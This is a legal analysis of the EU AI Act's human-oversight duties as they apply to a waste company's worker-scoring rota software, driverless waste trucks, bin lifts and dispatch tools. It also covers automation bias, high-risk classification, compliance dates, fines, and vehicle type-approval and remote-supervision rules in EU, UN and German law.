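As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias and does not mention others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a program less than a human even when the program is more accurate. The drafting history doesn't explain the choice. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. In an opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments on the subject and warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases, but the final recitals do not include this explanation.

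The Act's only explicit duty concerning automation bias, in Article 14, falls on the provider, which must enable people to remain aware of the bias. But the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychologists attribute it to tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, training, how far people must answer for the results, and how the screen presents information, among other causes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest.

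Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by interpretation. Article 26 requires competent, trained and supported overseers, and they suggest defining competence and training based on the priorities in Article 14. The deployer would then also have to enable awareness of automation bias, as far as it controls the causes. The waste company, for example, would have to consider whether it asks one planner to check too many scores at the end of a long shift. The reading is plausible, but they claim no more than that, because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

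A second argument is about how much the provider has to achieve. The easiest way to comply is to add a notice, such as a line in the manual telling planners that people tend to over-trust software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to stop there, but argue that Article 14 requires measures that actually make this bias less likely, because it requires oversight to be effective. The wording weakens their argument, because the clause refers to enabling people "to remain aware", and awareness of a habit may do little to change it. Cutting a planner's workload could reduce the bias without making the planner more aware of it, so the best remedies may fall outside the literal text. No court has had to decide the question, because the duty does not apply yet.

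If it did apply and a loader complained that the planner had approved an unfair score, that one decision would prove little, since the planner may have been careless or may have agreed with the program. Demonstrating a bias usually takes many observations, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the practical route for now. An expert could review what the company told its planners, or look at the time stamps. If a planner approved 500 rotas in about four seconds each, that would be evidence of bias. The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a minimum of only six months, so if a loader complains after eight months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

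Even with the logs, it can be hard to establish what the right answer was, and without a right answer to compare against, nobody can show that the overseer relied too much on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which the provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the tool's measure. But the difference is a single person, and the employer may reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law doesn't settle such cases by a fixed ratio.

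The clause could also lead providers to overcorrect. A provider anxious about automation bias might present every score as doubtful, so that planners override good scores along with bad ones. The provider would be safer legally, but the waste company and its crews would suffer from the extra mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier think the clause might reflect a preference for human error over machine control. That seems to describe the text correctly, though nothing in the drafting history confirms that the legislators intended it.

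### Which office software the Act covers

One part of the employment category in Annex III covers AI systems used to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and to monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain an example very close to the rota program. A retail or logistics company uses a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, how often they accept offered shifts, and ratings from customers and managers. Lower-ranked workers get less important and possibly fewer shifts, and lower variable pay. The Commission treats this system as high-risk.

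If the waste company bought a simpler program that assigned rounds only by the hours workers enter as available, their driving licences and how near they live to the depot, the program would fall outside the category, because these are neutral facts about the job. The draft gives a forklift permit as another example. But proximity and other neutral criteria must not serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

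Systems that exist only for safety also fall outside. In-cab alarms like those in Mesa would be excluded if nobody used them for anything else. If the company included each driver's alarm total in annual appraisals, it would be using the cameras to evaluate performance.

Scoring crews instead of individuals probably changes little, because the draft's description of profiling includes information about a group of individuals, and a crew of two is a small group anyway.

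Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that fall into a listed use but don't materially influence decisions. A provider may rely on it if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission's examples include a program that compiles workers' own attendance entries into a monthly report without scoring or flagging anyone. A waste company could use such a program without any of the high-risk duties. The provider would still have to document its assessment that the exception applies and register the program in an EU database, though the Digital Omnibus shortened the required entry.

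The rota program cannot use the exception because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work, and the program's 0 to 100 score does this. Splitting the program into one module that scores and another that fills in the rota would not make it eligible, because the Commission assesses such combinations as a whole.

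The company also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a planner approve each rota. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) likewise states that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". Human involvement can matter to the exception, but only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

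Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exception because the provider assesses its own system and no authority checks the assessment before the sale. A provider might claim that its tool only flags unusual appraisals for a manager to review. If the manager then follows the flags without thinking, which is automation bias, the tool is influencing decisions. But the clause on automation bias doesn't apply, because the provider has already classified the tool as not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check the safeguards in that clause before claiming the exception. The Commission's draft narrows the gap by requiring the manager's review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", but the provider still makes the first judgement about whether it will be.

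### What the provider and the waste company must each do

| Matter | Provider of the rota program | Waste company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Runs a risk management process and reduces risks by design | Uses the program according to the instructions |
| Data | Uses training and test data of suitable quality | Ensures that the data it controls, such as attendance records, are relevant and representative |
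| Oversight | Builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the company | Assigns competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Records | Makes the program log events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Writes the instructions, including the oversight measures | Tells workers and their representatives before first use, and tells people when the program helps decide about them |
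| Entry to the market | Carries out the conformity assessment itself and registers the program | Registers its use if it is a public authority |
| Problems | Corrects the program and reports serious incidents | Informs the provider and the authority, and suspends use if the program may present a risk |

No outside body has to examine the rota program before it goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, third-party assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, so the provider's own judgement of what counts as effective oversight usually stands until an authority questions it.

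Article 27 requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems, and to describe how they will implement human oversight. This duty probably applies to a company that collects household rubbish as a public service. Article 2(11), as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

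The company can also unintentionally become a provider. Data Protection Report lists several ways, such as putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system or creating an AI agent for performance management. A depot manager who sets up a general-purpose assistant to rate the loaders every month may have made the waste company responsible for all the duties in the middle column.

Data protection law applies separately. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a rule against solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the automated score was decisive for the final decision, even if a person had full power to decide otherwise. The waste company could therefore train its planners, warn them about automation bias and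 comply with Articles 14 and 26, and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR if the planners nearly always follow the score.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, nobody yet has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, but the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

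The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully sold unit is enough to qualify the whole type and model for this exemption. If the provider sells the rota program to one customer in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, and there is likely to be dispute over whether retraining the scoring model counts as a significant change.

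Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. This rule clearly covers a city's own waste department, but it is less certain whether it covers a company that the city owns.

### Fines

A provider or deployer that breaches the duties in the table can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. A software provider with 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million would therefore face a fine of at most €1.2 million for a rota program that nobody could oversee. Member states write the detailed rules, may use warnings and other non-monetary measures, and decide whether and how far to fine public bodies,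 so a municipal waste department might not be fined for a breach that would get a private competitor fined.

These are maximum amounts, and how much an authority would impose for weak oversight is unknown. The authority would first have to show that the oversight was ineffective, which is difficult for the reasons above.

### Guidelines and standards

On 19 May 2026, more than three months after its 2 February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines to help companies work out whether their systems are high-risk. It took comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, and a final version will probably appear before the high-risk rules apply.

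The published guidance on high-risk AI systems doesn't explain how to comply with Article 14. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted in late May that guidance on the obligations was still to follow. The Digital Omnibus confirms that the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and now also expressly on Article 26. It sets no date for them, but it does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements together with existing product law.

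Harmonised standards will matter even more to providers. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission made its request in May 2023. In 2025 Laux and Ruschemeier noted that the standards that might tell providers how to make overseers aware of automation bias had not yet appeared, and in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

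Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. This could take the form of a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The most rigorous option would be to test each oversight arrangement on real people, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies are keen to impose that burden on every high-risk system.

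## Whether Article 14 applies to a waste vehicle

Anyone who has read that the AI Act requires human oversight of dangerous AI will probably assume that this covers a driverless waste truck. The argument has four steps:

1. The truck's automated driving system (ADS) is a safety component, because people can get hurt if it fails.
2. Annex I of the Act covers the truck, and the truck needs outside approval before anyone can sell it.
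3. An AI system that meets both conditions is high-risk.
4. Every high-risk AI system must meet Article 14.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth is false for road vehicles and, since July 2026, for machinery.

### The driving system is a safety component

The European Union's Digital Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component. A safety component is now a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Under the amendment, a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The old wording left "safety function" undefined, and legislators feared that this drew too many systems into the high-risk class.

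A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency. A manufacturer could not rely on this exclusion just by marketing the ADS purely as a means of saving labour, because Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply the same reasoning to lane assistance in cars. The system is a safety component if it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision, even if the provider intends it only to make driving more pleasant. This reasoning also fits an ADS, which steers all the time. The draft counts misclassification and late reactions as malfunctions, so an ADS that mistakes a child's scooter for cardboard has clearly malfunctioned. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, which is easy to show for a truck weighing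 18 tonnes or more on a residential street.

Automatic emergency braking qualifies by its purpose alone. Software that finds the most fuel-efficient order of streets qualifies on neither ground if its errors only waste fuel.

### The truck needs outside approval

The product laws in Annex I include those on motor vehicles. These require an outside assessment called type-approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer can put it on the market.

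The draft guidelines mostly describe assessment by private testing organisations called notified bodies. But the Commission applies its method to every sector in Annex I and accepts "equivalent mechanisms". It would be strange if approval by a public authority counted for less than a certificate from a private body.

### Annex I has two sections

The argument fails at the fourth step because Annex I has two sections, and very different rules apply to high-risk systems in each. Section A lists laws that follow the EU's common model for product safety, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Article 14 will apply directly to high-risk AI in these products. Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, including those for road vehicles and aircraft.

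Article 2(2) excludes high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 14. As amended, it provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) is the classification rule, and Article 60a covers tests in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, Article 111 deals with systems already on the market, and Article 112 deals with future reviews of the Act.

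An ADS can therefore be high-risk without having to comply with Article 14. Article 26, on the deployer's duties, and Article 99, which sets the fines, are also missing from the list. If a supervisor's stop button did not work, an authority could not fine the manufacturer under the AI Act and would have to act under vehicle law.

The reasons are clearest for aviation, where the Digital Omnibus says the aim is to take account of AI requirements without interfering with the sector's existing governance, assessment and enforcement. The legislators presumably had the same reason for their treatment of vehicles, whose manufacturers already answer to an approval authority.

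The truck's video link doesn't bring the ADS under Section A, which also covers radio equipment, because the ADS is a safety component of the truck and not of the radio. The Digital Omnibus also added Article 6(1c), under which an outside assessment doesn't count if it is required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals.

### The indirect route for vehicles

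Article 14 can still influence the rules for trucks through Article 109, which adds a paragraph to Regulation 2019/2144, the EU law on the general safety of vehicles. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules under that law for AI systems that are safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account".

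Article 109 places this duty on the Commission and places no duty on truck manufacturers. A resident who thinks the remote supervisor has too many screens cannot rely on it against the waste company. The duty applies only when the Commission writes new rules. Article 109 has applied since 27 July 2026, so it did not bind the Commission when adopting earlier rules, and it sets no deadline for replacing them.

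It is less clear how much the Commission must do. "Taken into account" is weaker than "complied with", and seems to let the Commission depart from Article 14 where vehicles need something different. For instance, the Commission could reasonably decide that nobody should be able to override emergency braking while it is stopping the truck. However, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) of the Digital Omnibus, the sectoral laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Recitals are not binding, but this one would make it awkward for the Commission to ignore human oversight altogether.

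Even if the Commission copied Article 14 word for word, the resulting rules would cover the system but not the staffing of its oversight. Article 109 refers to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which sets requirements for the system itself. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, is in Section 3. Any duty to employ enough well-trained remote supervisors would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as national traffic law or workplace safety law.

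A city can close some of this gap by contract. It can buy trucks only from a manufacturer that meets Article 14 voluntarily, or write the substance of Article 26 into its agreement with the waste company. The Commission's draft mentions that operators of critical infrastructure may similarly demand compliance when they buy an AI system.

### The bin lift and the transfer of machinery

A waste truck is partly a vehicle and partly a machine. EU machinery law excludes type-approved vehicles but covers machinery mounted on them, such as the lift and the compactor. Until July 2026 the AI Act treated the two parts differently, because it listed vehicle law in Section B and machinery law in Section A. Article 14 was due to apply directly to a camera system that stopped the lifting arm when a child came close, but not to the ADS that drove the truck.

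The Digital Omnibus ended this difference by moving the Machinery Regulation, the EU law on machine safety, to Section B. The legislators explained that the two laws might overlap and that manufacturers of AI-enabled machinery needed simpler rules.

They gave machinery a stronger substitute than vehicles have. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are legal instruments that let it amend parts of a law, to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Three features make this firmer than Article 109:

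- The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection.
- They must apply by 2 August 2028, the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products.
- They must also cover the manufacturer's quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Article 26 is missing here as well, so the deployer's duties do not carry over.

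Until machinery law has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the standards written for the AI Act is also presumed to comply with machinery law. A standard on human oversight written for Article 14 could therefore affect the design of a bin lift to which Article 14 doesn't apply.

The delegated acts may not be ready in time, because the Commission has to draft them, consult experts and give Parliament and the Council two months to object. The amending regulation contains no fallback if they are late. The Machinery Regulation's ordinary safety requirements would still apply, but without the additions for AI.

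### The "road traffic" objection

The best remaining argument that Article 14 applies directly relies on point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A driverless truck drives in road traffic, and Article 2(2) limits the Act only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), whereas Annex III systems are high-risk under Article 6(2). If the ADS also fell under Annex III, Article 14 could apply directly from 2 December 2027.

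The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that introduces the law, encourages this reading by giving transport as its example of critical infrastructure in which AI safety components are high-risk.

The European Commission's draft guidelines strongly support the opposite reading. The Commission interprets "management and operation of road traffic" as traffic control and the running of intelligent transport systems. It adds two conditions, that the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and that its user is a road authority or transport-system operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. A critical entity is an organisation that provides an essential service under a separate EU law on resilience.

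The example fleet meets none of these criteria. The ADS drives one truck and does not manage traffic. It protects people near the truck but does not keep the road network intact. The waste company is not a road authority. The examples on the European Commission's online service desk include a system that adjusts traffic lights and another that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, but none that drives a vehicle. A bridge sensor that warned of an approaching loaded waste truck could therefore be high-risk under Annex III, while the truck's ADS would not be.

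A city that is a designated road authority and also operates its own waste trucks would meet the condition about who uses the system, but not the condition about what it is used for. That might change if one AI system both drove the trucks and switched traffic lights in their favour, because switching the lights is traffic management.

The Commission's draft requires a member state to have designated the user as a critical entity. This condition rests on the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, but the words "road traffic" in Annex III carry no such limit, so a court might drop the condition. The draft also lists a real-time translation tool for transport staff as a high-risk safety component, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule that merely supportive systems don't count.

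But the objection would probably fail even without the draft. Managing road traffic ordinarily means directing the flow of vehicles, as a control centre does, rather than driving one of them. The wider reading would also bring the driving software of almost every automated car under Article 14, which would defeat the purpose of putting vehicle law in Section B. The Digital Omnibus has a rule for systems that fall under both Section A and Annex III, but none for systems that fall under both Section B and Annex III. This may be an oversight, but more likely the legislators did not expect the two to overlap.

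### The guidelines are still a draft

There appears to be no final version of the guidelines as of early December 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a lawyers' briefing dated 12 November, still refers to draft guidance. The Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

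The draft predates the Digital Omnibus, so the final text will need corrections. It uses the old definition of a safety component and the old list of articles that apply to Section B, which lacks Article 60a. Its treatment of machinery also predates the transfer. The conclusion about trucks is unaffected because it comes from Article 2(2) itself. The answer to the "road traffic" question relies more on the draft, and the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in its introductory chapter that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

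### Testing on real streets under Article 60a

Article 60a, which the Digital Omnibus added, is the only provision of the AI Act that connects Article 14 directly to a driverless truck. It lets member states allow manufacturers to test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, to check whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could use such a trial to find out whether remote supervisors can effectively oversee its trucks, though the law doesn't require the trucks to meet that standard.

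The article is optional for member states. A country that wants to use it must adopt a framework, alone or with other countries, and notify the Commission before putting it into practice. The framework must require a testing plan agreed between the manufacturer and the competent national authority, which for a truck would normally be a vehicle authority. It must also provide for effective governance and accountability, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Road authorities and others who control public infrastructure have to cooperate and remove practical obstacles.

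Article 60a also includes most of the conditions in Article 60, the Act's general rule on real-world tests. They include a time limit of six months, which the manufacturer can extend by another six, and effective oversight by qualified people with the necessary training and authority. A year-long pilot like the one in Brussels would just fit within the extended limit. A waste company would therefore have to provide competent supervisors during a trial under Article 60a, but the AI Act does not require it to do so once the same trucks are in regular service.

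Another borrowed condition, that people who take part in a test must generally give informed consent, is harder to apply on a street. A loader can sign a form, but a cyclist who happens to meet the truck cannot, and it is unclear whether the cyclist is taking part in the test.

Article 60a is also ambiguous about existing vehicle law. Tests must comply with that law, but the law's requirements must not prevent the article from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A manufacturer might read this as permission to test a truck that does not yet meet every type-approval rule, but an authority might read it more narrowly, as a ban on using those rules to block a trial altogether.

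The Act's regulatory sandboxes are a separate scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before sale. They are open to Section B products only to the extent that the product law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 60a can therefore be used for trucks earlier than the sandboxes can.

### Five cases

Which product law governs a vehicle depends on how it is built as well as where it works. Vehicle type-approval law defines a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a maximum design speed above 25 km/h. The example fleet's trucks drive themselves at no more than 20 km/h, but they are ordinary trucks that can go faster with a driver, so they remain motor vehicles. A purpose-built collector that could never exceed 25 km/h would probably count in law as a machine, even if it looked like a small truck. The same is true of most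 robots that travel along the pavement at walking pace.

It is uncertain whether the lifting arm's AI is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, this depends on a list of more hazardous products in the Machinery Regulation. The list includes manually loaded trucks that collect household refuse and have a compression mechanism. That covers a rear-loader into which workers throw bags, but not a side-loader whose arm does all the lifting. It is debatable whether it covers a truck where a loader wheels each bin to a lift. The list also includes certain safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and it is arguable whether these include a camera system that the manufacturer trained once and never updates. A manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk class by choosing to assess its own product under harmonised standards, because the Commission looks at the kind of product,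 not the assessment procedure.

A depot raises a similar problem. A robot built only to move containers around a yard is machinery. But a normal road truck has a type-approval, even if its ADS works only inside the depot gates and never drives on a public road. Either machinery law or type-approval law might govern that ADS. Both are now in Section B, so Article 14 would not apply directly.

Article 14 can apply directly only to dispatch software. As with the rota program, this depends on whether the software allocates work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits. Legal 500 lists task-allocation tools as typical high-risk systems without that qualification, which is broader than the Commission's draft. Software that only decides which truck goes to which street is normally outside the high-risk class. It could become a safety component if an error might send a truck somewhere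 dangerous, such as an icy hill outside its operating conditions, and nothing on the truck would stop it.

| Case | Governing law | Does Article 14 apply? | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a public road | Vehicle type-approval law (Section B) and national traffic law | Not directly. The Commission must take it into account in new vehicle rules | Firm, unless a court reads "road traffic" very widely |
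| Small pavement robot | Probably the Machinery Regulation (Section B), with national or local rules on using pavements | Not directly. If the AI is high-risk, machinery law must reflect it by August 2028 | Uncertain, because it depends on the robot's speed and construction |
| Bin-lifting arm | Machinery Regulation, even when mounted on a truck | Not directly. If the AI is high-risk, machinery law must reflect it by August 2028 | Firm on the governing law, uncertain on whether the AI is high-risk |
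| Machine inside a depot | Machinery Regulation and workplace safety law | Not directly. If the AI is high-risk, machinery law must reflect it by August 2028 | Firm for a purpose-built machine, uncertain for a road truck that drives itself only on site |
| Dispatch software | AI Act, through Annex III, if it allocates work by workers' behaviour or traits | Yes, from 2 December 2027. Normally no if it only assigns trucks to streets | Firm for software that scores workers, uncertain if an error could send a truck into danger |

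## Human supervision in vehicle and machinery law

Article 14 does not apply directly to a driverless truck, so the rules on who has to watch or help it come mainly from vehicle law, which works in two stages. An approval authority first examines the truck and its ADS, under common EU rules in place since 2022. National traffic law then determines whether the approved truck may work on particular streets and who has to be available while it does. National traffic law still differs between countries, and most requirements to provide a person come from it.

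### The two operators in EU type-approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the ADS of vehicles that need no driver. It defines an on-board operator, who is inside the vehicle, and a remote intervention operator, who is outside it and may do the same things from a distance if that is safe. Either of them may:

- activate, restart or deactivate the ADS;
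- ask the ADS to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to its safe state;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is standing still;
- ask a vehicle that has stopped in this way to creep to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h;
- choose or change the route and the stopping points;
- help passengers.

Neither operator may drive the vehicle. If a sensor fault stops a waste truck across a tram line, the remote supervisor can request a move off the rails, but the ADS steers, using whatever equipment still works.

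Both definitions apply only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so EU type-approval does not require a supervisor if the manufacturer can show that its truck is safe without one. If the safety concept relies on a remote operator, the truck must have cameras that show the operator the truck's surroundings, and the operating manual must state that the operator is necessary. The authority attaches this manual to the approval certificate. A city buying trucks should check the manual for that statement before it decides how to staff its control room.

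The loader in the example fleet doesn't fit either role well. The on-board operator has to be inside the vehicle, but the loader works beside it. A loader with a handheld control would literally be a person outside the vehicle who can intervene remotely, but the drafters evidently had a control room in mind. The regulation also gives a vehicle's occupants a way to request a stop, but this doesn't cover a worker at the tailgate, who has more reason to want one.

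The ADS must bring the truck to its safe state when it can no longer drive or reaches the edge of its operating conditions, and nobody has to approve this. It should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a truck travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 1.4 seconds, over about 4 metres.

Afterwards, under the regulation, the truck may move again only once the ADS's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. The manufacturer therefore chooses whether a human is involved in the restart decision, including after a collision. A self-check may establish that the sensors and brakes work without establishing that an injured person is out of the way, so a city might reasonably insist on a human decision after a collision.

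People can still drive these vehicles in limited ways. A truck with a driver's seat may be a "dual mode" vehicle, which a driver operates on some journeys and the ADS on others, switching only at a standstill. The example fleet's trucks are dual mode vehicles. On other vehicles, a person may take manual control at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after a safe-state stop. That person may use a remote control from outside the vehicle, but must be within 10 metres and see it directly. These provisions do not cover driving from a control room.

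The approval authority also has to test how the truck and its supervisor interact. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Commission's research centre, quotes the rules, which require the tests to include a remote operator overriding the ADS. The authority must also check a selection of critical situations, such as a lost connection or an absent operator. The manufacturer's safety concept largely determines how the truck should respond.

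The truck must log each request to the remote operator and each operator input, with a time stamp accurate to one second. The log can show that an operator took 40 seconds to answer, but not reliably whether they pressed stop before or after the truck began to brake.

### Whether a waste truck fits a covered use

The regulation covers goods vehicles for only three uses. The first is carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, which fairly describes the work of a truck that collects bins on mapped streets. The second, called hub-to-hub, is travel on a predefined route between fixed start and end points, and would suit a truck that hauls compacted waste from a transfer station to a landfill. The third is automated valet parking, which could help at the depot.

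Waste trucks probably count as vehicles for the "carriage of goods", although rubbish is an odd kind of goods and the crew spends much of the shift loading it. Vehicle law already treats ordinary waste trucks as goods vehicles, and they carry tonnes of material from one place to another. If an authority disagreed, the manufacturer could still apply another way, because the regulation also accepts applications for some special vehicles, including self-propelled machines built to perform work instead of carrying loads, provided they meet the same requirements.

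Two of those requirements matter especially for waste collection. If the operating conditions include reversing, the ADS must drive as competently backwards as forwards. The truck must also pose no more overall risk than manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The comparison should presumably be with a crewed waste truck stopping among pedestrians, because a motorway lorry faces different dangers.

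Driverless vehicles reach the EU market through a small-series scheme that exempts them from some ordinary approval rules, as long as registrations of each type stay at or below 1,500 a year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited numbers from 24 March 2026, but only for valet parking. The Commission reasoned that parking systems were ready for large-scale production and that new UN rules on steering and braking allowed them to meet ordinary approval requirements.

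Valet parking systems may not exceed 30 km/h. The tests include a person overriding or deactivating the system from outside the vehicle and, separately, from inside. A waste company could in principle buy any number of trucks that park themselves under these rules. For trucks that collect waste, the 1,500-vehicle limit still applies. It won't affect a city that needs 50 of them, but it caps how many a manufacturer can sell across 27 countries, and so how widely it can spread its development costs.

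An approved truck does not automatically have permission to operate, because the regulation lets member states set their own rules for the circulation of driverless vehicles and for their safe operation in local transport services.

### UN Regulation No 185

A second route to approval is close to taking effect. UN Regulation No 185, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026, sets common requirements for automated driving systems. It covers all three classes of goods vehicle, including the heaviest, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the papers of the UN's vehicle working groups.

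The UN regulation on self-driving cars should enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement objected. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely because the parties that voted in June did so unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early. Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a different agreement, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition.

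The regulation distinguishes driving features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over when the system asks, from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, explains that the system must verify the fallback user's readiness before handing over control. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, which the UN calls a "mitigated risk condition". A waste truck whose only crew member is on the pavement could use only features that don't need a fallback user, because the loader can't be expected to drop a bin and climb into the cab.

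For those vehicles, the regulation does not require anyone to be ready to drive, and it is vague about remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal that counted 19 references to "remote" in the text, but only remote termination was defined. The UN working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version did not address (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

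The working group has since tried to fix some of this through guidance, which cannot create new duties. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would use both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" to describe a system that gets help with tactical decisions, such as whether to pass an obstacle, while it continues to do all the driving. Under another proposal, if a police officer waves a waste truck away from a burst water main, the manufacturer could have a remote person deal with the instruction or let the officer drive the truck.

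In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested sorting remote support into four kinds: termination, which disables the system until somebody lifts the order; fleet management, which involves only observation; assistance; and driving (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The example fleet's supervisor would do the first three but never drive. The UK also raised the possibility of requirements for what an automated driving system does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. This is probably the most useful rule missing from the text, but it may take some time, since final proposals for the next amendments are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

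### Germany's technical supervision

Germany legislated for driverless vehicles before the EU did. In a 2021 bill published by the Bundestag, the government said that European type-approval law always assumed a driver and so gave no adequate basis for vehicles without one. The resulting sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act took effect on 28 July 2021, and a detailed ordinance followed on 1 July 2022.

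The Act allows vehicles to drive themselves within an approved operating area, provided that they have a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, no driver is necessary, but a natural person must hold this role and be able to intervene in an emergency. Under the ordinance, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, this person needs a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as training and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. France also requires a licence for the vehicle's class, and *Remote intervention* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, separates the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures.

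The German supervisor's main power is to approve a manoeuvre. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid white line, the waste truck may not cross the line by itself. It has to stop in its safe state, propose a way round, send the supervisor enough data to judge whether this is safe, and wait for approval. The Act also allows for systems in which the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre when the truck can't handle the situation. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which describes the draft law, emphasises that even then the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering.

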